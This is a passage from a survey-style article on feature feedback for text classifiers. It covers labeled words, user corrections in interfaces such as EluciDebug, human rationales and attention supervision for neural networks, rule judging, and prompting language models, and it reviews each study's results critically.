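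According to *LLM-FS-Agent* (2025), an earlier system called LLM-Select could compete with statistical methods without seeing any of the data, but only if the model was large enough. *LLM4FS* (2025) reports that newer models such as DeepSeek-R1 performed about as well as statistical methods overall and slightly worse in some cases. Results improved when the model applied a statistical method to about 200 data points.

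*When Do LLMs Help with Feature Selection?* (Memar, Wang and Agah, 2026) reports a more controlled comparison on six data sets. For the three classification tasks, it measures AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Features chosen by Llama-3.3-70B gave an average AUC of 0.878, and those chosen by the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B gave 0.819. Four statistical methods scored between 0.889 and 0.910. Those methods had seen the full data set, including the test rows, but statistical methods still generally did better than the LLMs when limited to the training rows.

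However, using every feature gave an AUC of 0.909, so choosing features could improve almost nothing on these tasks. Feature labels help most when labeled instances are scarce, but the final classifier here trained on 60% of each data set. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about whether a language model could help someone who has labeled seven documents.

The study provides evidence that language models use the meaning of feature names, as people do. The researchers replaced the names with anonymous codes and had Qwen choose the same number of features. On the three tasks that involved predicting a number, average R², the share of variation that the predictions explain, fell by 0.196. Shuffling the names among the columns lowered it by 0.161. On the classification tasks, AUC fell by only 0.016 and 0.008. Because the prompts hid what the model was supposed to predict, names might matter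 more in normal use.

*Learning to Explain* (2026) tests several language models on a task closer to highlighting, in which they classify sentences and mark the words that justify the answer. It compares these marks with small sets annotated by people. With the best of seven prompts, precision was 0.58 and recall 0.77 on sentences from movie reviews. The model found most of the words that people had marked, but over 40% of its own marks were on other words. On ungrammatical sentences, where the evidence is usually a specific error, precision was 0.85 and recall 0.92. These scores are probably somewhat optimistic because the paper used such small sets to choose the prompt.

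The choice of model mattered more for grammar than for movie reviews. F1 ranged from 0.37 to 0.81 for grammar, but only from 0.60 (GPT-3.5) to 0.69 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) for movie reviews. These models, like those Memar and colleagues tested, date from 2024 or earlier, so current models would probably do better.

Two people then checked a sample of the model's highlights. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.84 for movie reviews and 0.64 for grammar. The 0.84 is not directly comparable with the 0.28 to 0.35 that Sullivan and colleagues found, because the checkers worked on single sentences instead of whole reviews and both started from the same suggestions. Two people who review the same machine's highlights may agree partly because neither changes much.

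### Which errors matter

Missing a relevant word seems to do little harm. Raghavan and colleagues compared their participants with a simulated perfect annotator who marked all 20 correct features and nothing else. On Middle East politics, people found only 55% of the features but matched the perfect annotator's efficiency of 0.72. On the hurricane task, they found 56% and again matched it, at 0.62. Words on the same subject tend to occur together, so a few of them probably carry most of the information. The scaling method also keeps unmarked words in the model, where they can still gain weight from labeled documents.

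Marking too many words is riskier, but the evidence is less consistent. Imperfect answers reduced efficiency the most on cars and motorcycles, where people found 81% of the correct features but nearly half their marks were wrong. Efficiency was 0.40, against 0.66 for the perfect annotator. For company earnings, precision was about the same, but efficiency did not drop. The harm presumably depends on which wrong words people mark, since a word just below the cutoff is still a useful clue, while an irrelevant one adds noise.

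The training method matters too. In the study by Druck and colleagues, the person who reached 90% accuracy on baseball and hockey after 90 seconds had a precision of only 0.54 on that task, so GE worked well despite the extra words. DUALIST worked less well with weak clues on Reuters.

Errors in the same direction are more likely to bias a model. The participant who labeled mostly course words is the only example here, but the resulting bias is consistent with how naive Bayes works, because labeling many course words gives that class far more evidence than the other classes. An interface could reveal the problem by showing how many labeled words each class has.

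Adding annotators helps with errors that only a few of them make. If one person in five overlooks "goalie" or clicks the wrong button, the other four can outvote the mistake. A vote can't correct an error that they all make, such as rejecting an abbreviation that none of them recognizes. It also can't settle what to do with "Dave". Five sensible people would all reject it, which would count as an error against the answer key. Their classifier might also lose some accuracy on the same collection, because the test messages come from the same hockey fan.

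## Studies of users correcting a classifier

People can also judge words after a classifier has started using them. If a message lands in the hockey folder because of the signature "Dave", the software can show the user this reason, and the user can delete the word. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, call this approach *explanatory debugging*. Their prototype, EluciDebug, looks like an email program with folders for hockey and baseball. It repeats four steps:

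1. A naive Bayes classifier predicts a folder for each message and displays its confidence.
2. The user selects a message and sees the reasons for the prediction. Words appear larger the more strongly they favor one sport, and a bar chart compares the sizes of the two folders.
3. The user moves the message to the right folder or edits the list of words that the classifier uses. Each word has a bar for each sport, which the user can drag up or down. The user can also delete words or type in new ones.
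4. The classifier updates all its predictions and marks the ones that have changed.

Dragging a word's bar in EluciDebug changes the word's pseudo-count, much as labeling a word does in DUALIST. In DUALIST, labeled messages gradually outweigh the pseudo-counts, but EluciDebug rescales the pseudo-counts after each new label so that a correction keeps its strength. Users may find this reassuring, but mistaken corrections also keep their strength.

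### Corrections to an email filter

An earlier study let people suggest any correction they liked. Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues (2009), in *Interacting Meaningfully with Machine Learning Systems*, gave 13 students with no computer science background printed emails belonging to an employee of the energy company Enron. Each email came with a program's choice of folder and an explanation, which was a rule, a list of keywords or a similar message. The students said or wrote on the page what the program should change.

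Nine of the 13 participants found the rules easiest to understand. The keyword lists were reasonably clear except for the words that counted against the chosen folder, which no participant commented on favorably. This is a problem for explaining linear classifiers, because those words affect the score as much as the words in the folder's favor.

Of the 331 suggestions and criticisms, 53% concerned which words the program should use and 12% how much weight they should have. Reweighting single words could not address many of the others, such as requests to treat "w-2 form" as a unit or to recognize that a sender was the company's chairman. The students disagreed with the program on 28% of the messages. They were right on 22% of all messages and wrong on 6%.

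The researchers then tested whether the suggestions about words would have helped, using two of the folders, Personal and Enron News. A naive Bayes classifier trained on 50 messages, plus up to 11 more that the students had checked, and then sorted 371 others.

One version turned the students' suggestions into constraints. It removed any word a student had rejected, and it required each proposed word to count toward the chosen folder and to predict it better than the ten best words the student had not picked. The other version, *user co-training*, used the proposed words to find more training data. It searched for unlabeled messages that contained many of a student's words for a folder and that the classifier also tended to put there, then added the ten clearest cases to the training set.

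The table gives the percentage of messages that each version sorted correctly, averaged over the students.

| What the classifier used | Feedback on keyword lists | Feedback on similar messages |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected folders only | 64 | 64 |
| Corrected folders, with words as constraints | 59 | 61 |
| Corrected folders, with user co-training | 77 | 68 |

The effects of the constraints varied widely around the averages. One student's suggestions raised accuracy from 44% to 79%, while another's lowered it from 65% to 30%. With only two folders, 30% accuracy means the classifier put most of the Personal messages in Enron News.

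Stumpf and colleagues found several reasons for the poor results. Students often proposed words that the classifier had already learned, such as "enron" for Enron News. Some proposed too few words to change any decisions. In other cases, the constraints made the classifier's weights worse overall.

User co-training did better, perhaps because it never forced a weight to take a particular value. However, 283 of the 371 test messages were Personal, so a filter that put everything in that folder would have been 76% accurate. Some of the gain may have come from choosing the larger folder more often. The improvement was also not statistically significant for feedback on similar messages.

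### Which training methods tolerate ordinary users

*End-User Feature Labeling* (Das, Moore and colleagues, 2013) tested word feedback from a larger group of 43 people, none with a background in machine learning. Participants received 24 labeled newsgroup messages about computers, medicine, space and items for sale, and had 12 minutes to highlight anything they thought would help a program sort future messages. They saw no predictions or suggested words.

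Participants chose an average of 32 features each. About 40% of these were not in the program's vocabulary, including phrases such as "space shuttle" and pairs of separate words such as "cold" with "flu". The participants' features had less than half the information gain of an oracle's, partly because the oracle's best word for medicine was "writes", which no participant chose and which has no obvious connection with medicine.

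The researchers designed a method for such feedback, based on *locally weighted logistic regression*. It trains a new classifier for every message it has to sort, and gives more weight to training messages that resemble that message:

weight of a training message = exp( −distance² / k² )

The constant k controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. Labeled words adjust the distance. If someone has labeled "puck" as hockey and a new message contains it, the hockey messages in the training set move closer to the new message and the baseball messages move farther away. A label has no effect on a new message that doesn't contain the word, so a wrong label can do only limited damage.

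This method, DUALIST's pseudo-counts without the EM step, and an SVM that combined scaling with pseudo-documents all did better with the participants' labels than with no labeled words. The pseudo-counts gave the best results. But F1 was up to about 0.10 lower with the participants' labels than with an oracle's.

Methods that also learned from unlabeled messages depended more on the choice of words. With ten oracle words per class, GE reached an F1 of 0.823 and an SVM with provisional labels reached 0.809, compared with 0.635 for a plain SVM without word labels. With the participants' words, the SVM with provisional labels fell below the plain SVM, and GE did worst. Das and colleagues point out that GE had only these words to learn from. In the more successful study by Druck and colleagues, people had chosen from words suggested by a topic model.

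Unlabeled messages sometimes helped. With the participants' words, a version of the local method that passes labels between similar messages did better than both the original local method and the other methods that use unlabeled messages. With oracle labels, however, it did worse than the original on three of six collections, so its success may depend on how the messages group together.

### Accuracy and understanding in EluciDebug

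Kulesza and colleagues tested the complete loop with 77 people who had little or no programming experience. Forty used EluciDebug, and 37 used a version that gave no explanations and let users correct it only by labeling messages. Both groups started with ten labeled messages and 1,185 unlabeled ones and had 30 minutes to make the predictions as accurate as possible.

On average, participants in the EluciDebug group added 34.5 words, deleted 7.4 of the ten initial words and labeled 47 messages. Participants in the other group, who could only label messages, labeled 182. The final F1 was 0.85 for the EluciDebug group and 0.77 for the other group. Each action by the EluciDebug group improved F1 about twice as much as an action by the other group.

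This advantage depended on a restricted vocabulary. The researchers started the classifier with only ten words to keep the explanations short, and the labels-only group could not add more. When they also trained classifiers on every word in the messages each group had labeled, the result reversed, with an F1 of 0.87 for the EluciDebug group and 0.94 for the labels-only group. Both groups had worked for half an hour, so without the vocabulary restriction, labels alone produced a better classifier in the same amount of time.

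The second analysis used only the labels. The EluciDebug group's labels alone gave a slightly better classifier with a full vocabulary than their labels and word corrections together had given with the short list. This suggests the corrections mainly made up for a limit in the interface. They could still be valuable when there are few messages to label, such as when a user has just created a folder.

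The study also tested how well people understood the classifier. Participants saw three short training messages about swimming and tennis, then explained how the classifier would sort 12 others. The EluciDebug group scored 15.8 out of 24, 52% higher than the other group's 10.4. Most of the difference came from questions about words that the classifier had learned to use even though they had no obvious link to either sport. On these questions, the EluciDebug group scored 6.8 out of 8 and the other group 2.8.

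However, the EluciDebug group could see a list of the classifier's important words during the test, and the other group could not. The result therefore partly measures whether people can use such a list. Neither group did well on questions about folder size, scoring 1.8 and 0.6 out of 8, although EluciDebug had explained the role of folder size beside every prediction.

People who understood their classifier better also tended to train a better one, but the correlation was weak (0.28). This figure combines both groups, so it may partly reflect the difference between the two versions. The extra controls did not seem to make the task harder, as the researchers found no difference in perceived workload.

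### Why a sensible correction can lower accuracy

A user usually corrects a classifier in response to one error, but changing a word's weight affects every message that contains the word. Suppose a linear classifier puts a hockey message in the baseball folder with a score of −0.5, and the explanation highlights "season". If the user raises the weight of "season" by 1, the score becomes +0.5 and the message moves to the hockey folder.

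Every other message that contains "season" once also gains 1 point, so any with a score between −1 and 0 will switch folders too. The change in the number of correct predictions is

hockey messages that switch − baseball messages that switch

Suppose a user corrects a misfiled hockey message, and 30 other messages also switch to the hockey folder. If 10 of those are about hockey and 20 are about baseball, the correction fixes 11 errors and creates 20. The classifier gets worse, even though the user was right about the message and saw it move to the correct folder.

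Wu, Weld and Heer (2019), in *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, studied how people choose features for a sentiment classifier, which judges whether a text is positive or negative. They first asked 100 crowd workers to decide whether to include particular phrases as features. The workers considered both a phrase's meaning and its reported effect on F1, but gave more weight to the meaning. When the two conflicted, the workers took longer to decide and felt less confident.

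In a second experiment, 25 machine learning practitioners added and removed phrases from a working classifier. After each change, they saw its F1 on one set of texts, and the researchers tested the final classifier on another. On average, the changes did not improve the classifier, and their effects seemed largely random. Even when a classifier improved overall, its performance rose and fell along the way.

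Wu and colleagues then simulated several ways of choosing features, with different datasets, learning algorithms and amounts of training data. None led to a significant improvement on new texts. User input helped in a few isolated cases, such as when regularization was extreme, but those classifiers were still poor.

Showing users a score after every change can also mislead them. If a change affects ten predictions in the texts used for scoring, and is equally likely to fix or break each one, it will fix more than it breaks 38% of the time by chance. A user who keeps every change that raises the score will therefore keep many useless ones, and the score will rise even if the classifier gets no better at classifying new texts.

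These results do not directly contradict the successes with labeled words. Practitioners in the study could include or exclude a phrase but couldn't say which class it indicated, so they gave the classifier less information than someone who labels "puck" as hockey. Wu and colleagues also caution that their findings may not apply to other tasks or kinds of interaction.

A word that looks like a classifier's mistake can be a useful predictor. Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024), in *A Case Study of Explaining Unintuitive Features in Sentiment Classification*, give the example of "problems", which predicts positive product reviews, probably because satisfied customers write "no problems". A user who saw the word highlighted in one review might well reverse its weight, causing the classifier to mislabel many others. The user would not learn of this risk from an explanation that only lists important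 words.

### Users want control even when it doesn't help

Ahn, Brusilovsky and colleagues (2007), in *Open User Profiles for Adaptive News Systems*, expected that people would get better news recommendations if they could edit the system's record of their interests. They built YourNews, which let users view and change this profile, and compared it with a version without this feature. Users liked the transparency and control, but with editable profiles the recommendations were worse on average, as were the precision and recall of the information that users collected.

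An interest profile works much like a set of word weights, so a change made because of one unwanted story can affect many later recommendations. That may explain the result, although the comparison of averages doesn't show which edits caused the harm.

*No Explainability without Accountability* (Smith-Renner, Fan et al., 2020) measured how people feel about explanations and corrections, separately from whether the corrections work. In the study, 180 crowd workers evaluated a classifier that sorted emails into hockey and baseball with about 76% accuracy. Half saw the three most influential words highlighted in each email. Participants could give no feedback, correct the predicted class, or name three words that the classifier should use.

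The table shows the percentage in each group who agreed that using the classifier would frustrate them.

| | No feedback | Feedback on the class | Feedback on words |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 50 | 27 | 23 |
| Three words highlighted | 73 | 62 | 48 |

Explanations increased frustration whether or not people could give feedback. The most frustrated group saw explanations but couldn't respond to them. In every group, at least 93% said being able to give feedback would be important. The researchers told participants that their feedback would take effect later but never used it to change the classifier, so the opportunity to give feedback was enough to reduce frustration.

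A second experiment, also with 180 people, used a classifier that was about 95% accurate. People were less frustrated overall, but those who had to name words without seeing an explanation trusted the classifier less. In both experiments, people generally expected the classifier to improve, even if they had given it no feedback.

Smith-Renner and colleagues therefore give designers a good reason to let users respond to explanations. But user satisfaction is not evidence that the responses improve the classifier. To test that, a designer has to measure accuracy on messages the user did not see while making corrections.

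### Limiting the damage

The most direct remedy is to show users the wider effect of a correction before they make it. When a user starts typing a new word, EluciDebug shows how many messages contain it. After each change, arrows and gray shading mark the numbers and predictions that have changed, and an undo button can restore any earlier state. The researchers tested these aids only as part of the whole interface, so their separate contribution is unknown.

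A user also can't tell from a count of messages whether a change will do more good than harm. The program could list the predictions that would switch so that the user can check a few. In the "season" example, five messages drawn at random from the other 30 would almost certainly include at least one about baseball. Checking them takes time, but the user's answers can also serve as new labels.

A user could also limit the number of messages that a correction affects, for example by giving weight to "hockey season" instead of "season". In the study by Das and colleagues, F1 was slightly higher when the classifier used the phrases and other features that participants had created than when it used only the words already in the vocabulary. But a narrow feature can be too rare to help much. Pairs of separate words had an average information gain of 0.011, compared with 0.040 for single words already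 in the vocabulary.

In *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, Teso and Kersting (2019) turn a correction into extra training examples instead of changing a weight directly. Suppose the classifier correctly labels a message as hockey, but does so because of the word "Dave". The user marks "Dave" as irrelevant, and the program adds copies of the message with that word changed and the hockey label kept. These copies are evidence that the label doesn't depend on "Dave". Other messages can outweigh them if the user is wrong, but it may take many corrections to change the classifier's general behavior.

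Wu and colleagues suggest giving people a broader view of the model before inviting changes, and asking them to do more than adjust single features, such as checking the quality of the training data or looking for patterns in the errors. There is some evidence that a broader view of the data helps. *AnchorViz* (Suh, Ghorashi and colleagues, 2019) tested a visual display for exploring unlabeled data. In the early stages of training, people who used the display built classifiers about as good as those built with uncertainty sampling and keyword search, but they needed fewer labels and chose features that generalized better.

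## Highlighted passages, neural networks and shifted data

Unlike the early word-counting classifiers, a neural network trained on a large amount of text treats "puck" and "goalie" as related before anyone labels a message. Feedback on words may therefore add little accuracy on messages from the same source as the labeled ones, but it might still help if the network has learned a shortcut that fails on messages from other sources.

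Most tests of this idea use rationales, which are passages that annotators highlight. A neural network has no single weight for "puck" that a person could adjust, but an annotator can highlight a passage without knowing anything about the model's features.

### Deleting the evidence

Zaidan and colleagues first used highlights to train an SVM on movie reviews. Their program deletes a highlighted passage from a review to make a *contrast document*, and requires the classifier to be less sure of the label without that evidence. For a positive review x with contrast document v, the constraint is

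w · x − w · v ≥ μ(1 − ξ)

Here w · x is the score of the full review, w · v is the score of the contrast document, and μ is the required drop. The slack ξ lets the classifier fall short of this drop, but adds a penalty. For a negative review, deleting the passage has to raise the score instead.

Suppose someone highlights "the plot is a tedious mess" in a negative review. The classifier records only whether a word occurs, so if "the", "plot", "is" and "a" also occur elsewhere in the review, deleting the highlighted passage removes only "tedious" and "mess". The constraint then requires these two words together to make the review more negative, and training the SVM determines how much each contributes. Many of the filler words in long highlights therefore don't affect the constraint.

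The method works with standard SVM software. The program subtracts v from x, divides the difference by μ and adds the result to the training set as an extra example. These extra examples resemble the pseudo-documents of Godbole and colleagues, except that each extra example represents a passage instead of a single word.

With 1,600 training reviews, highlights raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%. Highlighting only half the reviews gave 91.7%. An SVM trained on the highlighted passages alone did worse than one trained on full reviews without highlights, so the text outside the highlights also mattered.

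The gain per minute is much smaller. Zaidan and colleagues timed four annotators, and highlighting roughly doubled the time per review for three of them and more than quadrupled it for the fourth. A typical annotator could label and highlight about 800 reviews in the time it takes to label 1,600. The 800 highlighted reviews gave 89.3% accuracy, 0.8 points better than 1,600 labels alone, which is a difference of fewer than two of the 200 test reviews. The highlights also came from one of the researchers, who was unusually thorough and already knew the correct labels.

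In *Modeling Annotators*, Zaidan and Eisner (2008) replaced the fixed constraint with a model of how an annotator chooses what to highlight. They then trained the weights to explain both the labels and the highlights, so the method can allow for an annotator who misses evidence or marks too much.

### Penalizing the wrong reasons

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, moved the idea to neural networks by using gradients. The gradient for a feature measures how much the prediction would change if that feature changed slightly. Their training objective penalizes large gradients for features that a person has marked as irrelevant:

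loss = classification loss + λ₁ Σ_n Σ_d ( A_nd × ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log p(k | x_n) )² + λ₂ Σ θ²

A_nd is 1 if feature d is irrelevant in instance n and 0 otherwise. The inner sum runs over the classes k, and the last term is the usual penalty on large weights. A program can use a highlight in this way by marking everything outside it as irrelevant, although annotators often leave good evidence unmarked.

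For a linear classifier with two classes, the gradient penalty on a feature equals (1 − 2p)² times its squared weight, where p is the predicted probability of one class. This makes it similar to the method of Poulis and Dasgupta, which penalizes the weights of ordinary words more than those of relevant ones. The gradient penalty can also treat a word as irrelevant in one message and relevant in another.

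Ross and colleagues tested the method on images of handwritten digits. They added a gray square to one corner of each training image, and its shade revealed the digit. In the test images, the shade was random. An ordinary network reached 99.6% accuracy on the training images but only 55% on the test images. Marking the squares as irrelevant raised test accuracy to about 96%, which is what the same network achieved on images without squares.

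Feedback also reduced the number of labels needed in a toy task, where either of two pixel patterns was enough to identify the class. When the researchers marked everything except the corner pixels as irrelevant, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 examples instead of almost 10,000. Marking the corners as irrelevant made the network less accurate until it had plenty of data, perhaps because the other pattern was harder to learn.

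In these experiments, the researchers knew exactly where the shortcut was. They also had to set λ₁ without relying on validation accuracy, because validation data from the same source contain the same shortcut, so a network that used it would still score well. They advised making the classification loss and the gradient penalty about equally large.

*Attention supervision* uses highlights more directly. Many neural networks for text have an attention step that gives each word in a document a share, which determines how much the word contributes at that step. Training can penalize differences between these shares and a target based on a human highlight. If an annotator marks four words, for example, the target might be 25% for each of them and zero for the rest. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) combines several people's highlights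 into a target by keeping the words that at least half of them marked.

A third approach trains one part of the system to extract a passage and another to classify it. The classifier cannot use shortcuts outside the passage, but it also loses any useful context there.

### Why the original test data can hide a benefit

Suppose a collection has 500 hockey messages and 500 baseball messages. Hockey words such as "puck" occur in 450 of the hockey messages and none of the baseball messages. One hockey fan signs 150 of the hockey messages "Dave", including 15 of the 50 that contain no hockey words.

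A classifier that predicts hockey whenever it finds a hockey word makes 50 mistakes, for an accuracy of 95%. A second classifier that also treats "Dave" as a sign of hockey makes 35, for an accuracy of 96.5%. If an annotator's highlights lead the second classifier to ignore "Dave", its accuracy on this collection falls by 1.5 points.

Suppose a new collection has the same hockey vocabulary, and its only Dave is a baseball fan who signs 100 baseball messages. The first classifier is still 95% accurate, but the second makes 150 mistakes, which reduces its accuracy to 85%. The feedback, which lowered accuracy by 1.5 points on the original data, raises it by 10 points here.

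If nobody in the new collection signs as Dave, both classifiers score 95% and the feedback makes no difference. Feedback therefore helps on data from a new source only if the shortcut causes errors there and the annotator's reasons still hold.

### From movie reviews to other domains

Katakkar, Yoo and colleagues (2021) tested this on real text in *Practical Benefits of Feature Feedback Under Distribution Shift*, using two pretrained neural networks, BERT and ELECTRA. They trained both on 1,200 of the highlighted movie reviews with two kinds of feedback method. The joint method predicts the label and the highlighted words from a shared representation. The extraction method first selects words, then classifies the review from those words alone.

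The table gives the percentage of texts that each model classified correctly, averaged over five runs. The edited reviews are movie reviews that people changed to reverse their sentiment.

| Test data | BERT, labels only | BERT, joint | BERT, extraction | ELECTRA, labels only | ELECTRA, joint | ELECTRA, extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original movie reviews | 85.9 | 89.9 | 90.4 | 93.2 | 91.8 | 93.1 |
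| Edited movie reviews | 89.3 | 91.6 | 87.5 | 91.6 | 93.7 | 91.5 |
| Short movie review excerpts | 77.6 | 79.3 | 75.6 | 73.2 | 74.0 | 77.2 |
| Amazon product reviews | 78.1 | 83.5 | 92.3 | 72.8 | 75.5 | 84.2 |
| Tweets | 70.6 | 73.2 | 68.6 | 67.5 | 72.5 | 66.7 |
| Yelp reviews | 86.8 | 85.7 | 91.6 | 79.0 | 84.6 | 94.7 |

ELECTRA's results fit the hypothesis well. Highlights did not improve its accuracy on the original reviews, but the extraction method added 11.4 points on Amazon and 15.7 on Yelp. BERT's results fit less well, because highlights also raised its accuracy on the original reviews by at least four points. The benefits outside movie reviews were uneven. Extraction slightly lowered both models' accuracy on tweets, while the joint method raised it.

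Highlighting a quarter of the reviews was about as useful as highlighting all of them. With the joint method, ELECTRA's accuracy on Yelp was 84.5% with a quarter of the reviews highlighted and 84.6% with all of them. Katakkar and colleagues report that using a quarter of the highlights improved both models by about 6 points on both Amazon and Yelp, but in their table BERT improves by only 0.1 points on Yelp. *ER-Test* (2022) also found that a small number of human highlights could improve results on data from other sources.

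The researchers also tried an SVM with contrast documents. Highlights raised its accuracy from 55.7% to 74.8% on Yelp and from 50.9% to 68.7% on Amazon. Without highlights, the SVM did little better than guessing on either collection. Even on the original reviews it reached only 75.2%, well below the 86.9% that Zaidan and colleagues had achieved with 800 reviews. Its accuracy had also been higher with 900 training reviews than with 1,200, so highlights might have added less to a better-tuned SVM.

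### When the evidence depends on a comparison

Katakkar and colleagues ran the same comparison on *natural language inference*, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. Highlights gave no consistent benefit on this task. On a standard collection drawn from many kinds of writing, ELECTRA's F1 fell from 86.5 to 81.9 with the joint method and to 77.1 with extraction.

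This is probably because no single word indicates the answer. "A white dog drinks water on a mountainside" supports "there is a dog drinking water right now", while "a dog leaping off a boat" contradicts "dogs drinking water from pond". The words "drinking water" matter in both pairs, but only in relation to the other sentence. Annotators highlighted 80% of the vocabulary at least once in this task, compared with 21% in the movie reviews.

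A model trained on highlights could even learn a new shortcut, treating shared words as a sign that the second sentence follows from the first. The highlighted words in the two sentences overlapped more when the second followed from the first (0.30, on a scale where 1 means identical sets) than when the sentences contradicted each other (0.09). But the method matters as well as the task. Stacey and colleagues found improvements in natural language inference when they used highlights to guide attention.

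For sentiment, Katakkar and colleagues suggest that the highlighted words keep their meaning in other domains. Yelp fits this explanation, since it contained 78% of the highlighted vocabulary and 65% of the shared words still favored the same label. Amazon does not fit, because it produced some of the largest gains even though it contained only 46% of the vocabulary and only 48% of the shared words favored the same label.

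### What attention supervision changes

Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, examined whether models trained with highlights rely more on the highlighted words. They trained models on movie review excerpts, with 15 runs per method. When they used the highlights to supervise attention in the network's top layer, F1 on the original data was 94.3, compared with 94.4 without highlights. On four other review collections, F1 rose by 0.2 to 2.1 points.

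The match between the top layer's attention and the human highlights rose from 36 to 79, on a scale where 50 is chance. But other measures of each word's influence, which take the whole network into account, changed little or not at all. The network apparently satisfied the penalty in its top layer but still used other words in the layers below.

Ferreira and colleagues then forced the network's attention to match the highlighted words closely, using a measure that follows attention through every layer. The network relied more on those words, but F1 fell by about 3 points on the original data and by 1.5 to 2.5 points on the other collections. The small benefit of ordinary attention supervision therefore probably doesn't come from greater reliance on the highlighted words. Much of it came from fewer runs doing badly on new data, so the penalty may simply make training more stable.

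In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) compared four networks on tasks including sentiment, hate speech and argument detection. Attention supervision helped BERT recognize arguments about topics it had not seen in training, but the results varied by task and network. The researchers also measured how well a model could predict the label from the highlighted words alone. This measure did not indicate where highlights would improve training, so a project cannot use it to decide whether to highlight.

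### Judging rules as well as examples

A person can also judge a rule that the program proposes. *Interactive Machine Teaching by Labeling Rules and Instances* (Karamanolakis, Hsu and Gravano, 2024) presents INTERVAL, a system in which a person alternates between labeling documents and judging rules. The person first labels a document that the current classifier predicts with low confidence. The system then looks for rules that give this document the same label, cover at least 100 unlabeled documents and are at least 75% correct on the labeled ones. The person accepts or rejects the best candidate, and an accepted rule provides provisional labels for all the documents it covers.

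For a news story about India's prime minister, the person might accept "prime minister" as a sign of world news but reject "international", which is also common in business stories. Rules can use more than the words in the text. For the restaurant review "I have been to this restaurant 3 times. I won't go back", the system has a language model complete the sentence "Overall, the experience is ...". If the completion is "terrible", it becomes a feature that a rule can link to negative reviews. The rule also covers reviews that express the same opinion in different words.

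Karamanolakis and colleagues tested INTERVAL on six collections, starting with 20 labeled documents per class. After 100 questions, half about documents and half about rules, average F1 was 82.8. Asking only about rules gave 78.2, and the best active learning method that asked only about documents reached 76.1, so both kinds of question contributed. INTERVAL reached 76.2 after ten questions. Training on all the labels gave 88.0.

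These scores assume that a rule takes as long to judge as a document. On question classification, the mixture would still match document labels alone if a rule took twice as long to judge as a document, and on Yelp reviews if it took up to nine times as long. This margin is comfortable because people judge single words faster than documents, though a rule that combines several features may take longer.

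The study's main weakness is that the "expert" was a program that accepted a rule if it was accurate enough according to the true labels. A real person would have to guess how often "international" appears in business news. Wrong guesses could hurt the results, because the study also found that a rule set's precision mattered more than the number of documents it covered.

Plain word rules no longer seemed the best way to use a person's knowledge. Without expert feedback, automatically chosen words and phrases gave an average F1 of 64.6, while the richer rules gave 77.5. Removing word rules from the full system lowered F1 by only 2.6 points.

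### Stating the criterion in a prompt

With a large language model, a person can describe the classes in a prompt instead of writing rules. *In a Few Words* (Alexander and de Vries, 2025) tested what such a description should contain, using 1,000 search queries from people who wanted information, a particular website or a service such as a download. The table gives average F1 for two sizes of the Llama 3.1 model.

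| Contents of the prompt | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions of the classes | 0.377 | 0.610 |
| Definitions and keywords | 0.453 | 0.693 |
| Definitions, keywords and five examples per class | 0.577 | 0.631 |
| The same, with reasoning for each example | 0.529 | 0.667 |

The keywords were effectively labeled words, such as "buy" for services and "login" for websites. They helped both models, and the larger one did best without any examples. An older classifier built from keyword rules scored 0.743, but its lead over the best prompt was not statistically significant. Alexander and de Vries had helped design those rules for this kind of query, which probably gave the classifier an advantage.

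Search queries are also hard for a language model because they average about three words and give little context. Descriptions have done better on longer texts. In the YouTube experiment by Wang and colleagues, the advantage of prompts came from recall, which was more than 0.2 higher than with keyword rules or labeled examples. Overall accuracy was about the same for all three methods.

Prompts were also faster to write. On average, they reached 95% of their best F1 within five minutes, but people then struggled to improve them. One participant could not work out why a filter had removed "Jessica is the best". People who could recognize unwanted comments but not define them found labeling examples easiest.

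Longer explanations in a prompt do not always help. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), which classifies texts by attributes of the speaker, removed detailed rules and difficult cases from its prompts and kept only short definitions and one example. Gemini 2.5 Flash then did notably worse on five of nine labels. But on the label "serious", the three models that the study could compare directly did slightly better, perhaps because the rules were too restrictive.

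*Transforming Expert Knowledge into Scalable Ontology via Large Language Models* (2025) found even larger differences between models. Explanations written by people raised F1 by 18% for Claude Haiku 3 but lowered it by 24% for a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 that reasons before answering. Those written by a language model gave more reliable gains. In *Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection with Moral Rationales* (2026), adding a definition of hate speech to the prompt helped both models tested, and the best prompts also asked about the moral reasons behind the answer. These results all depend on the model, and current models are stronger than most of those tested.

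### Where labeled words have been superseded

If a capable language model is available, labeling words is no longer a sensible way to start a classifier for common topics and ordinary sentiment. A person can write "messages about ice hockey" without listing "puck", "goalie" and "rink", because the model has already learned what those words mean. This removes the main advantage of labeled words in the early experiments, which was to supply such information when few documents were labeled.

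Language models can also write the word lists. In *Stronger Than You Think* (2025), GPT-4o wrote keyword rules that covered more documents than human-written ones but were generally less precise. The paper still describes them as acceptable given the time they saved. *ScriptoriumWS* (2025) reports promising results from having models write labeling functions.

Keyword rules remain useful when a classifier has to run on little computing power. The rules that Alexander and de Vries tested could label 60,000 queries in ten minutes on an ordinary processor. Training the smaller Llama model on labels from those rules raised F1 to 0.769, but took nearly 12 hours on a specialized chip. A person may also know words that a language model doesn't, such as a company's internal abbreviations.

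Feedback about irrelevant features addresses a different problem, spurious correlations, which language models still learn. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) gives the example of training data in which correct answers happen to mention years more often. A model trained on this data could learn to favor answers with years, even when the year is irrelevant to the question. More examples from the same source would reinforce this bias, but a person could point out that the year doesn't matter.

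## Feature feedback when the target is a reward function

Unlike a classifier, which sorts existing messages, a robot or a chatbot has to choose what to do. To train one, developers need a *reward function*, which scores outcomes or behavior by how much people want them. Few people could write one for good driving or a helpful answer, so *reward learning* estimates it from human feedback, usually choices between two options. People can often say why they chose an option, and a reason such as "it keeps farther from the other cars" is a form of feature feedback.

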